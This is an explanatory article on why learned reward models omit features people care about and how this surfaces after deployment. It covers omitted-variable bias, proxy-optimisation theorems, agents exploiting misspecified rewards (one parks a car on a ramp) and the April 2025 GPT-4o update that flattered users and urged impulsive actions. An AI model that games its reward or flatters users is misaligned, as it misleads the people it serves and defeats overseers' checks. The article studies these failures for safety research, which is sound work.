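# Features a Learned Reward Model Leaves Out, and How to Find Them Before Deployment

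## What a reward model learns and what it can leave out

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that stands in for a person's judgement of the response. AI developers use reward models because people can usually pick the better of two answers even when nobody can write down the rule behind the choice, and because people cannot read everything a system produces in training. The true reward is the judgement that developers want the score to reproduce. They can only sample it by asking people, and a reward model can agree well with those samples and still leave out something people care about.

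Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) describes its three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

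### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that someone preferred. The "someone" need not be a person, since, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, point out, automatic checks and other language models also supply rankings. Developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number. To get from two numbers to a prediction about the label, they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

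P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2 and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that people will choose A 77% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice, which is 0.26 if the labeller chose A and 1.46 if they chose B. If they chose B, the next update raises B's score relative to A's. Training repeats this over the whole dataset until the average penalty stops falling.

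Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 give the same 77 per cent, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning. More generally, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) states that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score does not change the fit to the data. The subtraction also removes whatever the two responses have in common, and many omissions start this way.

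A finished reward model has three main uses. It can provide the training signal for a policy, the system whose outputs it scores. The usual objective is to maximise the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, the one from which training started. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n responses to a prompt without being retrained, and the user receives the one with the highest score. As an evaluator, the reward model grades responses so that developers can compare systems or filter data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes all three uses in work on mathematical and coding problems, along with searches in which the score decides which partial solution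 to extend. A mistake in evaluation affects only the response being graded, whereas training and selection favour high scores whether or not they are deserved.

### Omitted factors and stand-in features

Suppose a company trains a reward model on 100,000 preference pairs from general chat about recipes, travel plans, homework, and cover letters, with labels from crowd workers. On questions like these, the answer that sounds confident is usually also correct, and the workers tend to choose it. The company then uses the same reward model to score a health-information assistant. People ask that assistant whether a supplement helps with knee pain, and often the honest answer is that the trials were small and their results conflict. How well an answer's confidence fits the evidence matters far more here than it did for recipes.

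A feature is any property of a response, taken together with its prompt, that someone could in principle measure, such as length, correctness, politeness, or the fit between confidence and evidence. An omitted factor is a feature that affects the true reward but has too little or no effect on the reward model's score. A stand-in feature is one that the reward model uses because it correlated with the true reward, or with an omitted factor, in the training data. In the invented case, the omitted factor is the fit between confidence and evidence, and the company's model uses an assured tone as a stand-in. Machine-learning papers mostly call stand-in features shortcuts or spurious attributes. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) also uses this language, and warns that a policy aligned with a reward model that relies on shortcuts can behave differently from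 what people prefer.

Ignoring a feature is often right. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a table, near a laptop, a person and some clutter. The reward should depend on the distance to the laptop and to the person, but not on the distance to clutter such as an apple. They sort features into those the teaching data supervised well, those it left underspecified, and those irrelevant to the task. Only the underspecified features are candidates for omitted factors.

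Their set-up also makes the mechanism easy to see, because the reward there is a weighted sum of features. Put a weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula and the log-odds of preferring A become

w₁ · (difference in feature 1) + w₂ · (difference in feature 2) + …

where each difference is A's value minus B's. If the two responses agree on a feature, its term is zero whatever its weight. If two features always differ by the same amount, the data fix only the sum of their weights. Let feature 1 be an assured tone and feature 2 the fit between confidence and evidence, and let the true weights be 0 and 2. A model with weights of 2 and 0 then predicts every label in the dataset exactly as well, and so does a model with weights of 1 and 1. A large neural network has no such list of weights, but it faces the same lack of information, and something other than the preference data (its pretraining,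 its random starting point) settles the matter.

### Five ways a factor goes missing

The simplest reason a reward model leaves out a factor is that the factor never varied within the pairs it was trained on. A dataset may hold thousands of cautious responses and thousands of bold ones, but if each pair sets cautious against cautious or bold against bold, the reward model learns nothing about caution. Demonstrations can leave the same gap. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a person who ignores a feature while showing a robot a task. The observed demonstrations are then equally likely whatever the feature's true weight.

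A factor can also vary only together with another feature, as in the case of the weights 2 and 0. This is more misleading than plain absence, because the reward model appears to respond to the factor. Someone who inspects the company's chat data will find that well-founded answers score higher than badly founded ones, as they should. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not help. Fixing the problem requires pairs that separate the two features, such as a confident answer without evidence against a hedged answer that reports the evidence correctly.

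Sometimes the desirability of a response depends on a factor the labeller could not see, as when a crowd worker without medical training compares two claims about a drug. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists this problem under partial observability.

Hidden context is the reverse situation, in which the labeller used relevant information that the reward model's input does not contain. Suppose the company's workers saw the user's age in a side panel, while the model receives only the text of the conversation. The model's score then cannot reflect age, even though the labels do. Some developers give a reward model extra material, and Liu and colleagues' definition allows for a reference answer or an external knowledge base in the input. A larger dataset does not supply information missing from the input,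 so the developer has to change the input to include it.

Finally, a concept that training treated as one thing may cover two qualities that conflict in the new setting. In general chat, "helpful" covers both pleasing the reader and serving the reader's interests, and hardly any comparison pairs require a choice between them. But when a worried person asks about a lump, reassurance may please them most, while advice to see a doctor would serve them better.

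These causes overlap in practice. In the invented case, a confident tone was correlated with correctness, and the crowd workers could not have checked the medical claims. The causes are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ: new pairs, better-informed labellers, or a different input.

### Three kinds of deployment shift

A deployment shift is any difference between the data developers train a reward model on and the data they use it on. Researchers have worried about such shifts since the current research programme began. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called for a reward model that is accurate "on states the agent has never visited", because it would steer a system towards good behaviour and away from bad behaviour before the system had tried either. They knew of no principled way to build one, but suggested detecting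 unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person, or widening the training data.

The prompts a reward model scores can differ from those it was trained on. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes the typical case, in which a reward model trained on prompts from one domain labels responses in another. The responses can also change while the prompts stay the same, either because a different system writes them or because the policy has changed during training. Optimising against the reward model always shifts the responses somewhat, since its purpose is to change them.

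LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the effects of changing prompts and responses separately. They took a reward model that scores English summaries and translated the prompts (the source texts), the responses (the summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German. The model picked the preferred summary 72.3 per cent of the time in English, 70.3 per cent with only the prompts translated, 65.7 per cent with only the responses translated and 64.4 per cent with both translated. Its confidence also drifted further from its accuracy when the responses changed. This was one small model, and translation is a crude shift, so changing responses may not matter more than changing prompts in other cases.

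Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 different reward models. They found that policies performed markedly worse when the reward model was built from a different base model than the policy, or when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the policy's.

The third kind of shift is a change in who judges the responses or what standard they use. A clinician may reverse a crowd worker's label on the same prompt and pair of responses. Because the text is the same, a detector of unfamiliar text will not catch this shift.

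This shift is harder to measure cleanly, because datasets with different labellers tend to differ in everything else too. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. They acknowledge that prompts, response styles, labelling procedures and preferences may all change together between datasets. Most of their models learned from labels supplied by a weaker model, but this explains little of the poor transfer. Their figures imply that about 5.2 percentage points of the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets would remain even with the original dataset's own labels. Something in the data themselves did not carry over, though the experiment doesn't show whether it was the questions, the answers or the judges.

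Calling a reward model "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little without specifying the shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general, that good performance after one component changes does not establish good performance after another does. The hypothetical health assistant faces all three shifts at once. Its users ask medical questions, training against the score makes its answers steadily more assured, and a clinician's judgement is now the one that counts.

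### Why held-out accuracy misses all three

The standard test of a reward model is held-out accuracy. The developer sets aside some of the preference pairs, trains on the rest, and measures how often the model scores the preferred response higher in the held-out pairs. These pairs have the same prompt sources, response sources and labellers as the training pairs, so the test contains none of the three shifts, and a stand-in feature predicts the held-out labels as well as it predicted the training labels. In the invented case, a model that scores tone and a model that scores the fit between confidence and evidence get the same accuracy.

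Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models with similar held-out accuracy can score responses very differently. For each of three tasks, at each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, combining five pretraining seeds with five seeds for the later training on the task. Held-out accuracy barely varied, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But on summarisation and helpful dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their top score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since 16 responses from one policy will include near-ties. The differences in scores are harder to explain by near-ties. Models from a different pretraining run scored the top response well below the score it got from the model that had picked it. Models from the same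 run came closer to that score, and larger models did not close the gap.

A reward model's accuracy gives some indication of how well it will work in use. Malik and colleagues built the RewardBench 2 test set largely from human prompts that earlier tests had not used, and across 113 reward models, scores on it had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. For reinforcement learning, the scores served only as a rough filter for weak models, and some top-scoring reward models did little to improve a policy from a different model lineage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that developers fit the reward to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, so a reward that fits the comparisons well may still yield a poor policy.

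A missing feature is also harder to notice when it is rare. Suppose the preference in one of every fifty pairs in the company's chat data depends on whether confidence fits the evidence, and the reward model does no better than chance on those pairs. Its held-out accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, about as much as changing the random seed can shift it.

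## Why an ignored feature can matter in a new setting

Statisticians call the damage from leaving a relevant variable out of a model omitted-variable bias, and two features are enough to show how it arises. Let x₁ be how assured an answer sounds and x₂ how well its confidence fits the evidence, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the true reward is

R = x₁ + 2·x₂

so people like an assured tone somewhat and care twice as much about the fit. The reward model's only input is x₁. In the data the two features go together:

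x₂ = d·x₁ + noise

The noise is independent of x₁ and has variance 1 − d², so x₂ has variance 1 and its correlation with x₁ is d.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

R = (1 + 2d)·x₁ + 2·noise

Since the noise is unrelated to x₁, the best-fitting slope on x₁ is 1 + 2d. The 1 is the effect of an assured tone itself, and the 2d is the part of x₂'s effect that is counted as tone's. In training, d = 0.8, so the slope is 2.6.

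The variance of R is 1 + 4 + 4d, so the correlation between x₁ and R is ρ = (1 + 2d) / √(5 + 4d), which is 0.908 when d = 0.8. If the features follow a normal distribution and the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the response with the higher x₁ also has the higher true reward with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Ranking by x₁ alone therefore gives a pairwise accuracy of about 86 per cent, a respectable result for a reward model.

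After training the slope stays at 2.6, whatever happens to d.

| d in the new setting | Score gained per unit of x₁ | Average true reward gained per unit of x₁ | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 86% |
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 65% |
| −0.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.8 | 2.6 | −0.6 | 35% |

For the health assistant, d could plausibly be negative. When the trials are small and contradictory, the most confident-sounding answer usually overstates their results.

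In best-of-16 selection, the highest x₁ among the 16 responses averages about 1.77. Given these slopes, the score rises by 4.6 in every row of the table, while the true reward rises by 4.6 at d = 0.8, rises by 1.8 at d = 0, and falls by 1.1 at d = −0.8. At d = 0, selecting with a perfect scorer would raise the true reward by about 3.9, so the omission loses more than half of the possible improvement but doesn't make the responses worse on average.

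For simplicity, the example fits a straight line to the true reward, whereas real training fits the Bradley-Terry formula to noisy choices. The Bradley-Terry fit has a flatter slope, about 1.8 at d = 0.8, because variation in x₂ affects it in the same way as inconsistent labelling. Both fits rank responses in the same order, so their accuracy is the same.

More data will not help here, since 2.6 is already the right answer to the training problem. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) makes the general point that a machine learning system can fail an important requirement even with no estimation or optimisation error, if the training loss or data give that requirement too little weight.

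In the row with d = −0.5, the true reward has no correlation with the one feature the model uses. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that for any fixed, finite list of scoring criteria, there is some true reward that no weighted sum of the criteria correlates with. The paper offers the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail. The theorem leaves open whether any actual person's preferences look like that, but it does mean that no fixed, finite list of features is safe for every purpose.

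### A factor that never varied

Now suppose the reward model has both features as inputs, but the two responses in every training pair have the same x₂. The difference in true reward within a pair is then the difference in x₁. The model learns the correct slope of 1 on x₁, and its held-out accuracy is 100 per cent if the labels follow the true reward. But the training pairs don't determine the weight on x₂. If training happens to leave that weight at 0, accuracy is 65 per cent in a new setting where x₂ varies independently of x₁.

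A model with perfect held-out accuracy can therefore later fail in the same way as the one that scored 86 per cent, though the underlying error is different. The model gave tone too much weight when the features moved together, but when x₂ never varied, it weighted tone correctly and gave the rest no weight.

For a straight-line fit with both features as inputs, one expression covers both problems. The information that n pairs carry about the weight of x₂ is proportional to

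n × v × (1 − d²)

where v is the variance of the within-pair difference in x₂. If v is zero, no n is large enough. If d is 1, the same holds. In between, the cost is finite but can be steep: compared with uncorrelated features, a correlation of 0.8 multiplies the number of pairs needed by 2.8, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by 50. A few hundred pairs that differ in x₂ can therefore be worth more than another 100,000 of the old kind.

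In an example from robotics, *Position* (2026) reports tests of three reward models on videos of real robots failing. All three models' scores rose throughout, including during the frames that show the failure. The paper attributes this to signs of progress that accompanied success in the training data, and to a lack of explicit examples of bad behaviour. We would expect rising scores if hardly any training videos showed a robot seeming to progress while doing damage, though the tests did not isolate that cause. The models the paper tested ordered outcomes correctly 72 to 77 per cent of the time on simple pick-and-place tasks, and their accuracy approached chance on more complex tasks.

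Some evidence suggests the same is true for text. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes an experiment with four preference datasets. The experimenters trained a small scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using the same frozen language model, and tested all four scorers on the same pairs. Two of the scorers separated responses by reasonably large margins, yet did worse than a third whose training comparisons were better connected to those in the test. Large margins evidently do not make up for missing comparisons. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so the result supports the theory but does not settle how much coverage matters.

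A rare factor has little effect on either held-out accuracy or training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving system that learns to predict what human drivers do. On a wide road, it can always improve slightly by predicting small drifts to the left or right, while hazards are very rare. If one scene in 100,000 contains a hazard and the system gives even odds to hitting it, the loss in that scene is 0.69, which adds only 0.000007 to the average. An equally small improvement on ordinary roads would cancel that, so a developer comparing two systems by average loss could pick the one that crashes.

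### Models that agree on familiar data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. A pipeline is underspecified in this sense when its preference data cannot separate two features.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarises experiments on sets of models that differed only in the random seed used in training. The models were given stress tests, which measure performance on conditions that matter in use but are missing from the usual test. Fifty image classifiers performed almost identically on the standard test images, but on some tests with pixelated, blurred or otherwise corrupted images, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more.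 A model's result on one kind of corruption was a poor guide to its result on another. Pretraining on 300 million images did not remove the pattern.

The medical examples are more relevant here. Models that detect diabetic eye disease, trained with different random seeds, varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than standard tests would have suggested. The seed also influenced how much models that predict acute kidney injury from health records used traces of how the hospital runs as a stand-in for the patient's physiology.

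Preference training is underspecified too. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models agreed on held-out data but often disagreed about the best response. While training a summarisation policy against one of the reward models, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, and it fell most when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was small. The policy was moving towards summaries that the preference data gave less basis for ranking.

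Comparing seeds is an easy check, but it catches only some omissions. In the first example, where x₁ was the only input, every training run ends at a slope of 2.6, so the runs agree. The check also misses hidden context, which no training run can recover. Disagreement between runs is evidence of a gap in the data, but runs may also agree because they all share the gap and fill it in the same way.

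### When a policy pushes on the score

So far, d has described existing responses. A policy in training can produce new ones, which may raise x₁ while leaving x₂ unchanged or lowering it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically, with limited resources causing the trade-off.

The state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility (the true reward) rises with every one of them. A constraint function C limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The optimiser is given a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

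Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's running example is a feed that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As an illustration, suppose each attribute has a minimum of zero and the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16. Optimisation might first move it to 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state, with a total of 20. But the proxy can still increase, so optimisation continues until the feed reaches about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plot also shows an early gain followed by a fall, and utility eventually fell whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

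They prove in Theorem 1 that if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions, and the optimisation converges to some state, then every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. Suppose the optimisation has converged but diversity is still above its floor. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering diversity a little frees some of the shared allowance, which the optimiser can use to raise revenue slightly. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value, so the optimisation had not reached the proxy's maximum. The same argument works for any unmentioned attribute above its floor. The proxy doesn't have to penalise diversity for this to happen, as long as diversity uses some of the allowance that could raise revenue instead.

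The overall outcome can still be an improvement when one attribute ends at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since convergence alone does not make the final state bad. If the feed had started at 2, 2, 2 and 2, with most of its allowance unused, the final total of 14.1 would have been a large improvement on a starting total of 8.

Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimising any such proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. One condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, which loosely means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The other is that some attribute the proxy omits has a sufficiently low minimum value.

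A two-attribute case shows both at work. Suppose utility is s₁ + s₂, the constraint is e^s₁ + e^s₂ ≤ 10, and the proxy is s₁. The best state has both attributes at about 1.6, for a total utility of 3.2. With a floor of −5 for s₂, the optimiser ends at a total of −2.7, and with a floor of −10 it ends at −7.7. Lowering the floor from −5 to −10 therefore raises the proxy by less than 0.001 and reduces the person's utility by 5. If the constraint is instead s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, each unit taken from s₂ adds exactly one unit to s₁, so the total stays at 10 however far the process runs. This constraint fails the compactness condition. The harm in the first case comes from diminishing returns, because the optimiser keeps increasing the mentioned attribute even when a tiny gain requires a large loss in the unmentioned one.

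The paper offers two remedies and a combination of them. One is to have the optimiser hold all unmentioned attributes constant, which can be safe because, with the right proxy, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a large and unknown set of attributes constant.

The alternative is interaction, in which the person replaces the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the optimiser may destroy unmentioned attributes for almost no gain, because the person's best guaranteed result is then to switch it off at once. If the optimiser gives up unmentioned attributes only to gain mentioned ones, the person should choose a proxy made of the attributes they currently care about most relative to the resources they use. Small steps then improve utility until the attributes just inside and just outside the proxy matter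 equally. Combining both remedies, with a proxy made of the most and least valuable attributes at each step, leads to the best possible state. For a reward model, interaction would mean collecting new labels on the policy's current responses and retraining. The theory assumes that the person knows how much each attribute matters in the present state, but someone who has omitted a factor may not even know it exists.

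### Where the theorem stops applying

Much of this model is hard to apply to a language model's answers, but length and the reader's attention are both shared resources. A 200-word answer that uses 80 words on reassurance has fewer left for the evidence. For the health assistant, the competition depends on the question, because an answer can be both assured and well-founded when the evidence is strong, but more assurance fits the evidence less well when the evidence is weak. The same policy might therefore do no damage on half of its prompts and steady damage on the other half, and an average over all of them would hide the difference.

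The model also assumes that more of every attribute is always better. Many features people care about, including length and caution, are best at a moderate level, so the optimiser can improve them by reducing them. The model also assumes that the optimiser continues until it reaches the optimum, but policy training with a KL penalty and best-of-16 selection both stop well short of that.

A learned reward model seldom ignores a feature completely. More often, it gives the feature too little weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report that the philosopher Neth criticised the earlier model on these grounds, since a proxy can respond to every feature and still be simpler than what people value. They extend the model to such proxies and find a condition under which catastrophic ones exist, so giving a feature some weight doesn't guarantee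 safety.

### How small an error can matter

Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a proxy must be before unlimited optimisation is safe. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it always drives the true value to its lowest possible level in the limit. If there are finitely many states, with values from 0 to 1, and people rate none of them as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists as soon as the proxy may be wrong about a single state. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and four switch settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. If a proxy gives the crash 1.0 but is right about the other three settings, a strong optimiser will choose the crash.

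If people rate some states as perfect, a catastrophic outcome is guaranteed only when the proxy is wrong about all of those states and one more. Tasks with many excellent answers should therefore tolerate more errors than tasks with one. These claims describe what could go undetected but don't estimate how often training produces such a proxy. They also assume that the optimiser finds the bad state. But if the reference policy writes the one overrated answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 selection will return it for only about 16 prompts in a million.

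The errors can be small as well as few. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which the reward model gives a little credit to something people value only because of where it leads. Suppose reaching a goal has a reward of 100, the step just before it has a reward of −1, and the system needs about 100 moves after each success to get back to that step. Repeating this loop earns just under 1 per move. Now suppose the proxy gives the preliminary step a reward of 5 and is otherwise correct. Staying on that step earns 5 per move by the proxy, far more than the loop does, but the true reward is −1 per move, the worst possible. The paper attributes this sensitivity to two properties of the environment: the valuable state is hard to revisit, and a state that merely leads to it is easy to occupy. Stand-in features in text often have the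 second property, as with an assured phrase, which is easy to repeat.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the broadest claim in this literature, which concerns optimisers that know their environment well enough to maximise a fixed objective that scores outcomes. It derives a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain to avoid catastrophe, defined as true reward below a chosen safety threshold. If optimising a random objective earns about 0.01, the threshold is 0.5, and the optimiser could make no particular outcome more likely than one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A preference label carries at most one bit, so the company's 100,000 pairs would be far too few.

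The weak point is the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A reward model is meant to generalise from seen to unseen cases, and its pretraining text also contains a lot of information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to a crude form of generalisation, with perfect transfer within groups of outcomes and none between them. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but this also assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. They leave open whether the danger applies to systems that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, as they do with most systems trained on a reward model.

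The same paper also proves a more favourable result. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information above zero, optimising some proxy to a limited degree does better than the uninformed starting point. The limit is set by a KL penalty, much like the one in RLHF. The theorem does not specify where to stop, and it applies to a well-chosen proxy, not necessarily the one that training produces.

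### When an omission does no harm

Leaving out a feature does not always lead to a bad outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that a proxy need not become harmful and that stronger optimisation need not reduce what people want. The effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

Omitting a factor is harmless if the factor does not matter in the new setting. In the two-feature example with d = 0, cutting the true weight of x₂ from 2 to 0.2 raises the same reward model's accuracy from 65 to 94 per cent. Omitting a factor with a large weight is also harmless if all the responses being compared are alike on it. Evidence that an omission is harmless has to come from the new setting and from people who can judge the factor there, because a factor that is unimportant for recipes may matter in medicine.

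An omission can also be harmless because the correlation holds. It need not hold exactly, since raising x₁ helps on average as long as d stays above −0.5. But it must hold among the responses the policy will produce, and whether it does depends on why the two features were correlated in the first place. If they were correlated because knowledgeable writers tend to be both assured and accurate, the correlation will probably break, since a policy that learns to sound assured gains none of those writers' knowledge. If the stand-in feature is instead an accurate report of each trial's size and result, the correlation has a good chance of surviving optimisation, since a policy can hardly produce more of that feature without making its confidence fit the evidence better.

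Weak optimisation offers more limited protection. It helps where the damage begins only at the extremes, as in the recommendation feed, where stopping early would have captured the gain and avoided the loss. If the relationship has already reversed, even weak optimisation does harm. At d = −0.8, choosing the better-scoring of two responses lowers the average true reward by 0.3, and best-of-4 lowers it by 0.6. A developer who optimises weakly therefore still needs to know the sign of the relationship in the new setting, which held-out data from the old setting cannot show.

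## Cases in training and in released systems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern an optimiser that continues until it can't raise the proxy any further. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied ordinary trained agents instead. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different sizes on them, and scored the agents on a separate true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly because agents above a certain size adopted a different strategy.

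One of the flawed rewards, for managing a pandemic, penalized harm to health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger agents imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of infection, which limited both kinds of harm but risked public unrest. In a traffic task, the flawed reward used average speed in place of commute time. Small agents merged their car onto the highway, while larger ones parked it on the ramp, where it didn't slow other traffic but never finished its commute. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were still positively correlated, so a positive correlation did not guarantee that the true reward wouldn't fall.

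Pan and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand and used agents that were very small by current standards. Three years later, something similar happened in a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained at once that it flattered them. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which were more serious problems than flattery. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version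 on Monday.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it did not describe that signal. It called this explanation an early assessment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

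The omitted factor here is whether the assistant should agree with the user, and the stand-in feature is the user's approval. The combined reward gave this factor some weight, but apparently too little. Approval is a reasonable stand-in much of the time, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user finds out if a recipe fails, but someone who describes a quarrel and is told they were right may never find out that they weren't. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, so the prompts had changed along with the policy.

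Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version's mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old version. Users liked the new version, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to come back to it daily. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

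The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it counted thumbs ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for getting. If a test uses the same proxy as the reward, training that raises the reward will also raise the test score.

OpenAI reports that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, the company relied on the quantitative results instead, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

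The case is weak evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither of its accounts describes a training run without the thumbs signal. The restored version is also a flawed comparison, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and it was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people in mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases cover a much longer period than the few days the withdrawn version was in general use, so they provide little evidence about that version.

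### Whether approval teaches flattery

Controlled work can test whether the suspected mechanism is real. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known result that the best policy under a KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the score and β is the inverse of the penalty weight λ. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a mistaken user 20 per cent of the time, every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction, and β is 1. After training, the policy agrees 40 per cent of the time. If the reference policy had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the trained policy would agree just 2.7 per cent of the time, so a policy that rarely gives in to users is partly protected from a bad reward.

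Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

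In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether that agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right, but its source is unclear.

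This weakens the simple explanation that people just like flattery. It also suggests how a stand-in feature could form without biased labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is good in general. They did not train models on these datasets, so this remains a hypothesis.

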